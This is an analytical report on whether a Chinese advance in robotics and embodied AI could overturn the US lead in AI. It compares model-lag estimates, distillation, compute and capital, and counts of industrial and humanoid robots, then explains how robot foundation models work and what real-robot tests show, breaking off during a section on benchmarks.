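# Could a Chinese leap in robotics overturn the US lead in AI?

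## What the claim says and what the US lead consists of

In late 2026, US companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the most capable general AI models and have far more computing power than their Chinese rivals. Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoid robots, and factories in China install more industrial robots than those of all other countries combined. Some analysts argue that a rapid Chinese advance in robots, drones or other machines could cancel the US lead. These analysts make several different claims, and judging any of them requires knowing what the lead consists of.

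### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI models. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Most Chinese labs release their models this way, while most leading US models are closed, which means customers can use them only through the developer's own service.

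Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a robot, drone or vehicle. A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human shape, on legs or wheels, designed for places and tools made for people. In *Embodied AI* (2025), Pavlo Zvenyhorodskyi and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, warn against equating the two. Embodied AI has to perceive, decide and adapt, but a robot needs only the right appearance to count as a humanoid, and many humanoids do little more than sit at a reception desk and wave.

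A robot foundation model is a neural network, trained on many tasks, that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Developers usually build one by adding parts for vision and action to a large language model, which supplies the reasoning. Strong language models therefore also help a country build better robots.

### Three claims that often run together

The idea that Chinese robotics could overturn the US lead in AI covers three claims, and any one of them can be true while the others are false.

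- The robotics claim: China takes a clear lead in robotics. Counts of machines bear on this, but so do tests of what the machines can do unaided, and the origin of their parts. A country can own the most robots without having the best.
- The better-AI claim: a lead in robotics gives China better AI in general. Here the evidence has to come from outside robotics. Models trained on data from robots would need to do better at, say, mathematics or programming than similar models without that data.
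- The output claim: the US keeps its lead in AI models, but the lead matters less, because China turns AI into goods, services and weapons faster. Model test scores hardly bear on this. Better evidence would be the cost and productivity of robots in ordinary workplaces, and how quickly factories can make more of them.

Only the better-AI claim implies that the US would lose its lead in AI models. Under the output claim, the US would keep that lead, but the lead would be less valuable.

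None of the three covers speed. As a working definition, a sudden leap is an advance that most outside analysts did not expect and that changes which country is ahead within about a year. If China keeps adding factory robots at the rate forecasters expect, its lead will grow, but that would not be a leap. A startling demonstration would not count either if US machines still did better on the same tasks. Because China already makes the most robots, a leap would have to come where it is not clearly ahead, such as in reliable work without supervision.

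### How far Chinese models trail

The AI lead is usually measured in months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the analyst scaling01, distinguishes two ways to measure it. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier, which is a forecast and much less certain. Published figures are nearly always backward-looking.

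The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 in November 2025, so the backward-looking gap for K2.6 was at least five months. But the scores have wide margins of error, and the range for K2.6 was 148 to 159.

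Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), run their own tests. AISI measured models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, has a newer cyber estimate.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
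| Epoch AI, period since 2023 | Chinese and US models, general ability | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading US models, nine tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
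| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight model and closed models, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |

These rows measure different things. The category "open-weight" only partly overlaps with "Chinese", because some US companies publish weights and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. The cyber rows cover hacking, which is one skill among many, so they cannot stand in for general ability. The rows also do not establish a trend. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, which suggests narrowing, but Epoch AI's October figure comes from a different set of tests.

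A single release can make the gap look smaller or larger, depending on the test. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building what users see on a website) in rankings by the evaluator Arena. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3 was far behind the US leaders on hard hacking tasks in joint tests by AISI and CAISI. CAISI gave K3's cyber score a wide margin of error because the score came from one benchmark of 41 tasks.

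Expressing the gap as a percentage causes further confusion. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, put the gap at about 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc đang thu hẹp khoảng cách về AI với Mỹ* traces the number to Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the gap at 15 percent at the start of the year. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the best US model 65 points and the best Chinese one 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a gap of 28 percent. The index's methods had recently changed in a way that disadvantaged Chinese models. A percentage also depends on the scale. If one model scores 97 out of 100 and another 94, their scores differ by about 3 percent, but the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes.

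The true lag may be longer than the published one. Developers can tune models to public tests, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because testers sometimes run open models through outside hosts that degrade them. Comparing release dates also understates the US lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, adds about two months to the lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months before release, while Chinese labs tend to release quickly. Four to eight months is a fair estimate of the lag on public tests, but the gap between the labs' best internal models is probably larger.

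### Why distillation makes the lag hard to interpret

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong model, collects the responses and trains a second model on them, according to the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). The developer can target particular skills by choosing the prompts. Companies routinely distill their own models to produce smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about adversarial distillation, in which a developer extracts answers from a competitor's model without permission.

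Anthropic says distillation happens on a large scale. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the company reported in February 2026 that three Chinese labs had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress comes from distillation.

It is uncertain how much distillation helps Chinese labs. ChinaTalk relays an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that the top US labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, and that on past trends this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The think tank estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI observes. The distillation estimate relies on a few published experiments by the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and ChinaTalk calls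 the evidence scarce. ChinaTalk adds other benefits of following closely, such as buying older training data at a discount, and concludes that Chinese labs would trail by 13 to 14 months if they could not follow the US at all.

Beren (2026) disagrees in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, arguing that data from a frontier model gives a useful head start in training but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the impact of the operations Anthropic reported as very mixed, and notes that it is hard to know what else the labs used the models for.

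A lag of seven months fits two situations. Chinese labs may be almost as capable as US labs and a little behind, in which case an extra advantage from robotics could conceivably put them in front. Or they may be much weaker and keep up by copying, in which case the lag is little guide to their chances of overtaking, because a lab in front has nobody to copy. New safeguards against distillation may help show which is true. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation matters as much as the Institute for Progress believes, the lag should widen in 2027. Tom's Hardware mentions a possible lag of nine months, but that is a projection and also reflects tighter rules on renting chips in other Asian countries.

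### Compute and capital

The gap in compute is much larger than the gap in models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, cites an analysis of the product roadmaps of Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, and the US chip designer Nvidia. The analysis projects that Huawei's output will amount to 4 percent of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in how readers interpret these numbers. The numbers also compare only the two companies' planned output, so they don't measure how much compute each country can use. Huawei accounts for only about half the sales of Chinese-made AI chips in China. Chinese labs also rent or smuggle in foreign chips, and in the US, Google and Amazon design their own.

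Broader estimates still favour the US by a wide margin. The estimate of a 16-fold advantage for the top US labs counts the compute that Chinese labs rent abroad. Anthropic cites another study in which the US would have about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

Spending follows the same pattern. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, gave Congress the figures in April 2026, in testimony published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba's plan comes to roughly $18 billion a year, about a ninth of the average for those four, though this comparison leaves out other Chinese firms and the state.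 Chan also mentions China's new $138 billion national venture fund, which has embodied AI among its key targets.

The US advantage in capital is mostly in data centres. It weighs heavily against the better-AI claim, because this capital pays for training frontier models. It counts less against the output claim, because data centres don't make motors or assemble robots.

### Who makes the case, and in what form

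Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer make the most careful version of the claim. They describe five things Beijing hopes to gain from embodied AI: economic growth, labour for an ageing society, military strength, influence over countries that buy the machines, and progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do whatever people can. They argue that China has the supply chains and factories to scale up production quickly once the technology matures, and that the same factories offer places to use robots and collect data. If China scales up first, much of the world could come to depend on its machines.

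This conditionally supports the robotics and output claims. On the better-AI claim, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer report that some influential Chinese researchers think AI must interact with the physical world and learn from it to become truly general. They conclude that China could hold a decisive edge over the US in frontier AI if embodied AI turns out to be the key to AGI. They also list weaknesses, including China's limited access to advanced AI chips and its reliance on Western force sensors. Most of the Chinese experts they cite expect steady progress over five to ten years, which would not be a sudden leap.

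In January 2026 the same two analysts, Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi, made the case more urgently in the Washington Post. In *The next AI shock*, they describe the success of DeepSeek's model a year earlier as a warning and intelligent robots as the next surprise. The subheadline credits Beijing with a "dominant lead", but the article is more cautious. It says the technology is not yet commercially viable or widely deployed, and that China's efforts "could generate an early lead".

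Eric Schmidt, a technology investor and former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu go further. In *China Could Dominate the Physical AI Future*, an essay for Time, Schmidt and Xu (2026) write that China is already pulling ahead of the US in physical AI, a term they use to mean much the same as embodied AI. They point to falling hardware costs, China's estimated 70 percent share of the world market in lidar (sensors that measure distance with lasers) and a home humanoid that sells for as little as $1,400. Their central argument is that faster deployment creates a feedback loop, in which a country collects more data from its robots and uses it to improve the next ones.

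Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer identify a weak point in the loop, which is that Chinese developers often struggle to get factory data. Some industry leaders have asked the government to open up data held by state bodies and state-owned companies. Schmidt and Xu concede that many Chinese humanoids cannot reliably do skilled human tasks, and that US companies may still win through better software. Even a loop that worked perfectly would only show that robots get better at their tasks, and the essay offers no evidence that this would lead to better AI.

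Chan argues that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that spreads through manufacturing, health care and government, not AGI. He says they work on efficient models, wide adoption and physical machines partly because compute and capital are short. In June 2026, on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, he called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". This seems to contradict the Carnegie report, which lists AGI among Beijing's goals, but its evidence for this is a paper from a state research institute and the views of scholars such as Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University. Chan is describing government policy as a whole, and he accepts that some Chinese companies talk about AGI. If he is right, Chinese policy is trying to make the output claim true, and any gain in general AI would be a by-product.

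Even Anthropic, which ranks model intelligence as the most important part of the competition, accepts that faster adoption of near-frontier AI could give China advantages that outweigh its weaker models. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, is more sceptical. She objects in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many arguments that set Chinese strengths elsewhere against the US lead at the frontier mistake stated ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. Her warning applies to robots as well, because a five-year plan that promotes embodied AI is evidence of intent rather than achievement. Chan credits US firms such as Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind with currently having the best robot foundation models, and Waymo and Tesla with the lead in self-driving, but he doubts that US firms can match Chinese companies' production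 volume.

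## Counting the machines already in use

People who argue that China leads in robotics usually cite a count of machines. Many of these counts are useful, but they measure different things. Articles often confuse the number of robots that factories buy in a year with the number at work, or the number that Chinese companies make with the number that Chinese customers buy.

### Factory robots

The standard counts of industrial robots, such as the arms that weld and assemble in factories, come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. Factories in China installed 295,000 of them in 2024, 54 percent of the world total. The federation published its 2025 data in September 2026. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, installations in China rose 20 percent to 354,000, or 59 percent of the world total. Factories in the US, the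 second-largest market, installed almost 38,500, about one for every nine in China.

The operational stock, meaning all the robots in use at a given date, is a better guide to how much work robots do than installations, which cover a single year. China's stock was about 2 million in 2024, roughly 4.5 times that of Japan in second place, as Demaitre (2026) reported in *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*. The stock grows by less than the number of robots installed because factories also retire old ones. Factories worldwide installed about 600,000 robots in 2025, but the world stock grew by only about 400,000, to 5 million.

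Who makes the robots matters to the claim that China takes a clear lead in robotics. A decade ago China imported nearly three quarters of its industrial robots, according to *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Chinese makers supplied 57 percent of the robots that factories in China installed in 2024 and 55 percent in 2025. Their sales grew 15 percent in 2025, to 195,000 robots, but foreign suppliers' sales grew faster, by 27 percent according to *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua.

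Car factories probably explain part of this. Grant-Chapman and colleagues found that Chinese makers supply only 31 percent of the robots in China's car industry, but 59 percent in electronics, 80 percent in food and drink, and reportedly all in textiles. Robot installations in the car industry rose 38 percent in 2025 to a record 78,900. Chinese makers are strongest in industries that began automating only recently, and they still trail Japanese and European companies in the car industry, one of the oldest markets for robots.

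Grant-Chapman and colleagues also warn that some Chinese figures may be too high. Companies can exaggerate their robot purchases to collect subsidies, and start-ups have reasons to inflate their orders. The researchers consider sales outside China a better test, because Chinese makers compete there on more even terms.

The federation expects the Chinese market to grow an average of 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029, and world installations to reach 806,000 that year. On those forecasts, factories in China would install 430,000 to 520,000 robots in 2029, or 53 to 64 percent of the world total. China would keep a very large lead, but its share might hardly change.

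### Robot density and the missing workers

Robot density is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. China's figure was too high because it left out most of the workers. For years, people wrongly cited it as proof that China had overtaken the US in automation relative to the size of its industry.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) had put China's robot density at 470 in 2023, well above the US figure of 295. A later value of 567 also circulated. In April 2026 the IFR revised the Chinese figure to 166 for 2024, which placed China 22nd. The US ranked eighth with 307. South Korea led with 1,220, and the world average was 132. The IFR's website gives the same figures for China and the US.

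*China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a post by the blogger ameliakmichael, identified the error before the revision. The federation doesn't publish its worker counts, but anyone can calculate them by dividing the stock of robots by the density and multiplying by 10,000. For the US this gave 12.9 million workers in 2023, which matches official employment data. For China, 1.76 million robots at a density of 470 gave about 37 million workers, far too few.

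That number probably comes from the line for "urban non-private units" in China's statistical yearbook, which lists 35.8 million manufacturing employees for 2023. The category dates from the planned economy and excludes private and rural companies. China's 2023 economic census found 105 million manufacturing employees and another 18 million self-employed people. The later value of 567 has the same flaw, because 2 million robots at that density imply only about 35 million workers.

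According to Demaitre, the federation attributed the new figure to updated labour data from China's National Bureau of Statistics. The federation did not specify which series it now uses, but the same arithmetic suggests which one. Two million robots at a density of 166 imply about 120 million workers. The federation also reported that density had risen 17 percent in a year, which puts the revised 2023 density at about 142 and the 2023 workforce at about 124 million, almost exactly the census total with the self-employed included. The revision therefore more than tripled the count of workers without changing the count of robots.

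ameliakmichael had estimated a density of 167, but the close match with 166 is partly luck. That estimate was for 2023 and left out the self-employed.

Any article that puts China ahead of the US in robot density is using the old count of workers. The correction lowers China's density but not its total number of robots. At 307 robots per 10,000 workers, US factories have about 400,000 robots, a fifth of China's stock. The total matters more than the ratio for the claim that China gains by turning AI into goods and services faster. The low density mainly shows how much of Chinese manufacturing remains to be automated. The national average also hides highly automated factories. Grant-Chapman and colleagues describe a car factory in Chongqing where more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles help produce a car every 60 seconds, at 20 percent lower cost than traditional methods.

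### Why counts of humanoids disagree

There is no comparable standard count for humanoids. At least six organisations published totals for the first half of 2026, and the highest is more than double the lowest.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Makers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global, research firm | 19,100 | All |
| Counterpoint Research, research firm | Over 22,000 | All |
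| IDC, research firm | Nearly 25,000 | All |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, Chinese industry body | Over 30,000 | Chinese only |
| Frost & Sullivan, consultancy | 36,000 | All |
| Committee of 100, Chinese industry body | Over 40,000 | Chinese only |

The alliance's total for Chinese makers alone exceeds Western estimates for the whole world (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The figure from the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 is higher still, but the committee's report did not disclose how it counted shipments (廖, 2026).

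The three research firms roughly agree about the market leader, AgiBot of Shanghai, which shipped between 8,400 and 9,700 humanoids by their counts. They disagree more about smaller companies. Counterpoint credited the Beijing start-up Galbot with more than 1,100 robots, according to 聯合新聞網's *全球機器人上半年出貨飆增三倍 陸企包辦五強*. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* reported that IDC counted about 400. IDC also ranked Booster Robotics third with 1,000 robots, but Booster was not in Counterpoint's top five, although the fifth company on that list had shipped only 650.

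Different definitions are a likely cause. AgiBot alone sells full-size robots on two legs, smaller and cheaper ones, and robots on wheels, and each research firm has to decide which of these count as humanoids. IDC's revenue total comes to about $29,600 per robot. Frost & Sullivan reported $540 million for its 36,000 robots, according to 世界新聞網's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%*, or $15,000 each. Frost & Sullivan probably included many small, cheap models that IDC left out, although the two may also have measured revenue differently.

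Whether robots are counted when they are built, shipped or sold matters less. In 2025 Unitree, the second-largest maker, built 5,716 humanoids and shipped 5,511, but booked only 5,215 as sales because some customers had not yet formally accepted their robots. The highest and lowest of these figures differ by about 9 percent, far too little to explain totals that differ by a factor of two.

China's market share is also easy to misread, because some figures count humanoids made by Chinese companies and others count those bought by Chinese customers. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) traces the most quoted figure, 97 percent, to Smart Analytics Global. The Committee of 100 claims the same percentage for its much larger total. IDC's figure of 77.9 percent is the share bought by Chinese customers. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%,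 China Has 95% Market Share*, gives it alongside IDC's figure for the share made by Chinese companies, 95 percent. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) wrongly reported the 77.9 percent as robots that China had shipped.

The research firms agree that Chinese companies make nearly all the humanoids on the market. IDC's two percentages imply that Chinese makers sold at least 4,000 robots abroad in six months.

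US companies barely appear in these counts. Figure AI was the only one in IDC's top ten, with a few dozen robots. Tesla was absent, although Counterpoint credited it with nearly 5 percent of the 16,000 humanoids installed in 2025, or about 800, according to Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*. Tesla may be missing because it builds its Optimus robots largely for its own use, and a count of shipments to customers would exclude those. Adding several hundred of them to IDC's count would still have left the Chinese share above 90 percent.

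### What buyers do with humanoids

Most humanoids do not yet make or move goods. Research and teaching, performances and displays, and government data centres took 69 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8 percent in 2025, according to IDC figures reported in IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). At these data centres, robots perform tasks to produce training data for other robots.

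Counterpoint's breakdown is similar. More than 60 percent of the robots went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, about 19 percent to guiding visitors and helping shoppers, 13 percent to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehousing.

Smart Analytics Global seems to disagree, putting industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 percent. But "commercial" may include robots that a company hires out for shows or places at a reception desk, in which case all three firms could be describing much the same market. The 70 percent figure is therefore not evidence that most humanoids work in factories.

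Shipments rose to more than 16,000 in the third quarter, from an average of about 11,000 in the previous two quarters, according to Counterpoint, which counted more than 38,000 for the first nine months of the year. Places that serve the public accounted for most of the increase, according to IT之家 (2026). AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026. Galbot runs unstaffed shops, and its pharmacy project with the delivery company Meituan has moved from trials to daily operation.

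UBTech, a Shenzhen robot maker, shows how a company can climb the rankings without selling more factory robots. Its share of shipments rose from 4.4 percent in the first half of the year to 19.8 percent in the third quarter, or about 3,200 robots. Counterpoint attributes the jump to a new lifelike model that greets visitors and guides them around exhibitions. UBTech also makes the Walker S for car and electronics factories and hopes to ship 5,000 of them in 2026.

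Ethan Qi, an associate director at Counterpoint, said factories and warehouses were still at the proof-of-concept stage, and he expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. After the 2025 results, Counterpoint had predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72 percent of new humanoids in 2027. That forecast now looks ambitious, since manufacturing and warehousing together took 18 percent in the first half of 2026.

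Some of the demand comes from the state. The data centres are public projects, and Grant-Chapman and colleagues report that the state-affiliated telecoms company China Mobile bought $17 million worth of humanoids in 2025, some of them from Unitree, in which it has invested. Such orders help makers increase production and cut costs, but they are weak evidence that humanoids earn back their price.

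### Prices and the number of makers

The average humanoid cost just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, down from about $37,000 a year earlier, according to IDC. The drop overstates how much individual models fell in price, because buyers also moved towards smaller robots. Full-size industrial models cost much more. In 2025 UBTech sold 1,079 full-size humanoids for about 820 million yuan in total, or roughly $110,000 each, including services.

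Prices will probably keep falling. iDNES.cz reports that the Bank of America Institute expects the parts for an average humanoid built in China to cost less than $17,000 by the end of the decade, about half what they cost now.

Competition is part of the reason. In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, warned that the country had more than 150 humanoid makers. It feared that near-identical products would flood the market and leave less room for research. A year later there were still more than 140, according to *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

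The sales figures support the warning. Five companies shipped 85 percent of all humanoids in the third quarter of 2026. Even if the other Chinese makers had sold all the rest, they would have averaged fewer than 20 robots each that quarter. By the end of 2025, UBTech could build more than 6,000 robots a year, several times what it had sold that year.

Many of these companies will probably fail or merge, but that would not necessarily weaken China's position. The largest makers are growing, and at least one is profitable. Unitree earned 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. Spare factories would also help China meet a sudden rise in demand. But because of the overcapacity, the number of Chinese makers and the number of robots they could build are poor measures of demand.

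### Drones and driverless taxis

China's lead in civilian drones is older and firmer than its lead in humanoids. Outside estimates usually put the Shenzhen company DJI's share of the world market for consumer and commercial drones at 70 percent or more. China's aviation regulator had about 2.2 million drones registered at the end of 2024, and the US Federal Aviation Administration had more than 800,000 in 2025. The US figure undercounts drones because hobbyists there register once for all the drones they own. Neither register covers military drones.

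The two countries are much closer in driverless taxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 2,500 vehicles in service in November 2025. Three Chinese operators, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, each reported roughly 1,000 or more by early 2026, some of them outside China. Waymo also provided more rides, reporting over 400,000 a week in February 2026, while Baidu had reported a peak of 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. All these fleets are growing quickly, so the balance in the winter of 2025–26 may not hold a year later.

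### How many workers 38,000 humanoids could replace

Shipments are easier to judge when converted into an equivalent number of full-time workers. The calculation multiplies the number of robots by the share doing useful work and by their weekly hours and speed, both relative to a worker's. The table uses Counterpoint's figure of 38,000 humanoids and assumes a full-time worker works 48 hours a week.

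| Assumption | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share doing useful work | 10% | 18% | 100% |
| Hours per week | 48 | 96 | 144 |
| Speed relative to a worker | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| Full-time worker equivalents | 1,140 | 6,840 | 114,000 |
| Share of China's 105 million manufacturing employees | 0.001% | 0.007% | 0.11% |

The middle case counts only the robots that went to manufacturing and warehousing, using Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year. The cautious share is based on estimates by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotic-hand maker LinkerBot. He estimates that companies installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, and that at most a few thousand did real work. Zhou sells hands that are supposed to fix this problem, so he has an interest in stressing it. The hours and speeds are assumptions.

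In the middle case, nine months of world shipments replace one in every 15,000 of China's manufacturing employees. Counting the robots that guide visitors and help shoppers as useful would roughly double that share. In the generous case, every robot works more than 20 hours a day at full human speed, and together they still replace about one worker in 900. The calculation also counts all 38,000 robots as China's, although foreign customers bought some. It leaves out robots from earlier years, but adding the 16,000 from 2025 would raise the results by less than half.

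Humanoids therefore contribute almost nothing to China's industrial output today. Any current advantage in production comes from the 2 million industrial robots, which took many years to install.

By the same calculation, replacing 1 percent of China's manufacturing employees would take about 5.8 million humanoids on the middle assumptions, but only 350,000 on the generous ones. IDC expects makers to ship more than 750,000 in 2030 alone. Each robot does almost 17 times as much work in the generous case as in the middle one, so better robots could add far more output than another doubling of shipments.

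## Testing what the robots can do

Robots' abilities are harder to measure than shipments, because companies choose which videos to publish and most public tests cover short tasks at a table. Chinese models lead those tests, but several top US developers do not appear in the reported results. In one demanding test by university researchers, the best model completed only about one attempt in eight.

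### How a robot foundation model works

Most developers start with a vision-language model, a neural network that has learned from images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. It can recognise a cup and interpret "put the cup in the sink", but it outputs words rather than the numerical commands that motors require. Developers therefore attach a second network, often called an action expert, which converts the first network's internal representation of the scene and the instruction into joint movements. DM0.5, from the Chinese start-up Dexmal, uses this design, with 4 billion parameters in its vision-language part and 680 million in its action expert, according to *没有全科优秀，具身模型别想进入百万小时* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网.

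The model then learns from demonstrations. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training adjusts the model until it produces similar movements when it receives similar images and instructions. Developers usually train it at length on many tasks, then briefly on the job at hand, a step called fine-tuning. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained LingBot-VLA, a model from Ant Group's robotics subsidiary Robbyant, on about 20,000 hours of recordings from nine types of two-armed robot.

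The model produces a short burst of movements, the robot carries out some of them, and the cycle restarts with new images. Long delays are a problem because a cup that slips from a gripper falls 1.4 metres in 534 milliseconds, the computing time Dexmal's model used to need. Dexmal cut that to 57 milliseconds, in which the cup falls less than 2 centimetres. Most models are also limited by short memories, acting only on the latest image or the last few. DM0.5 can draw on the past 60 seconds, which helps when a robot has to cover three coloured blocks with cups and then uncover them in a set order.

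Copying people has limits, because demonstrations mostly show a task going well. A robot that drifts slightly off course soon reaches situations its training data did not cover. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries the task itself, a person or a program scores each attempt, and training makes the movements from high-scoring attempts more likely. This is slow on real robots, because each attempt takes time, can break things and requires someone to put the objects back.

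A method that needs fewer resources is to demonstrate the right movements wherever the robot fails. In November 2026 Robbyant gave 15 teams identical robots, the newer model LingBot-VLA 2.0 and 48 hours to prepare for three tasks, including sweeping rubbish off a table with two arms. *榜单之外* (2026), by the technology site 智东西, follows one team, EVA, which found that the model succeeded in only about 10 percent of attempts after training on the organisers' data. EVA let the robot practise, used AI tools to score the recordings, and had people demonstrate the tasks the robot had failed. After about seven rounds and more than 700 new recordings, the team finished in the top three.

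Developers vary this approach. DM0.5 and two American models, Figure's Helix and NVIDIA's GR00T, combine a slower network that interprets the situation with a faster one that controls the movements. Galbot's AstraBrain also predicts how the scene will change. Figure and Tesla in the US and AgiBot and Galbot in China build both robots and models. Physical Intelligence and Skild concentrate on models that can control other companies' robots.

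### Why running came before folding clothes

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026). Usain Bolt's world record is 9.58 seconds. But in the household, restaurant and shop contests at the same Games, most teams controlled their robots remotely, as 雷峰网 reported in *横扫最难赛场，复核满分，银河通用无遥操出战100%夺冠*.

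One reason is that robots can learn to walk and run almost entirely in simulation. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes how a virtual robot practises for thousands of hours, with reinforcement learning rewarding it for, say, keeping to a set speed without falling. Engineers measure how the real motors behave and build this into the simulator. They also randomly vary conditions such as friction and weight, so that real conditions fall within the range the robot has practised for. However, the robot learns an average solution, which is not ideal for any particular robot or floor.

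Walking also needs relatively little information. A robot can often walk using its joint angles, its sense of balance and the shape of the ground, without interpreting colour images. The networks that control walking have fewer than 10 million parameters, compared with almost 4.7 billion in DM0.5.

Better motors also helped. Newer ones use less gearing, so the joints give way on impact instead of breaking, and the controller can estimate the force at a joint from the motor's current. Frey and colleagues list Unitree's robots among those built this way.

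Handling objects is harder to simulate. A shirt creases differently each time someone picks it up, a crisp packet reflects light and crumples, and a microwave knob can snap if the robot's fingers are a millimetre out of place. The robot also has to recognise the objects and understand the task. Developers therefore need large models and many recordings from real robots.

A simple gripper can pick up a box. A hand with many joints can also use tools made for people, but it is harder to control. In one of Dexmal's demonstrations, the model slices a cucumber by coordinating a pair of hands that can move in 58 different ways.

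Touch sensing helps because fingers often hide an object from the camera just as they close on it. In the restaurant contest at the Games, robots had to pick up food with tongs without dropping or crushing it. Dexmal's robot estimates force from the motor current when it peels a cucumber, but this gives little information about where a finger touches an object or whether the object is starting to slip. Touch sensors on the surface of the hand could detect both. Frey and colleagues note that artificial skin with such sensors is still not durable enough and is hard to build into robots.

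In 2025, industry specialists told Mint that Chinese developers trailed US rivals in making dexterous hands (*Humanoid robots are lousy co-workers*). China may have narrowed that gap since. AgiBot's spin-off AgiLink has made more than 15,000 hands, though that figure doesn't measure how well robots can use them. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* described AgiLink's OmniHand 3 Ultra as the industry's first hand with touch sensing over its whole surface.

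### What tests on real robots have found

RoboChallenge is a public test that runs developers' models on real robots. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu and colleagues (2025) set 30 tasks, score complete successes and partial progress separately, and publish videos of all the tests. In January 2026 Spirit v1.5, from the Hangzhou start-up Spirit AI, took first place with a success rate of 50.33 percent, ahead of Physical Intelligence's π0.5, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026). 智东西 reported that by November the best model succeeded almost 70 percent of the time, up from just over 40 percent a year earlier.

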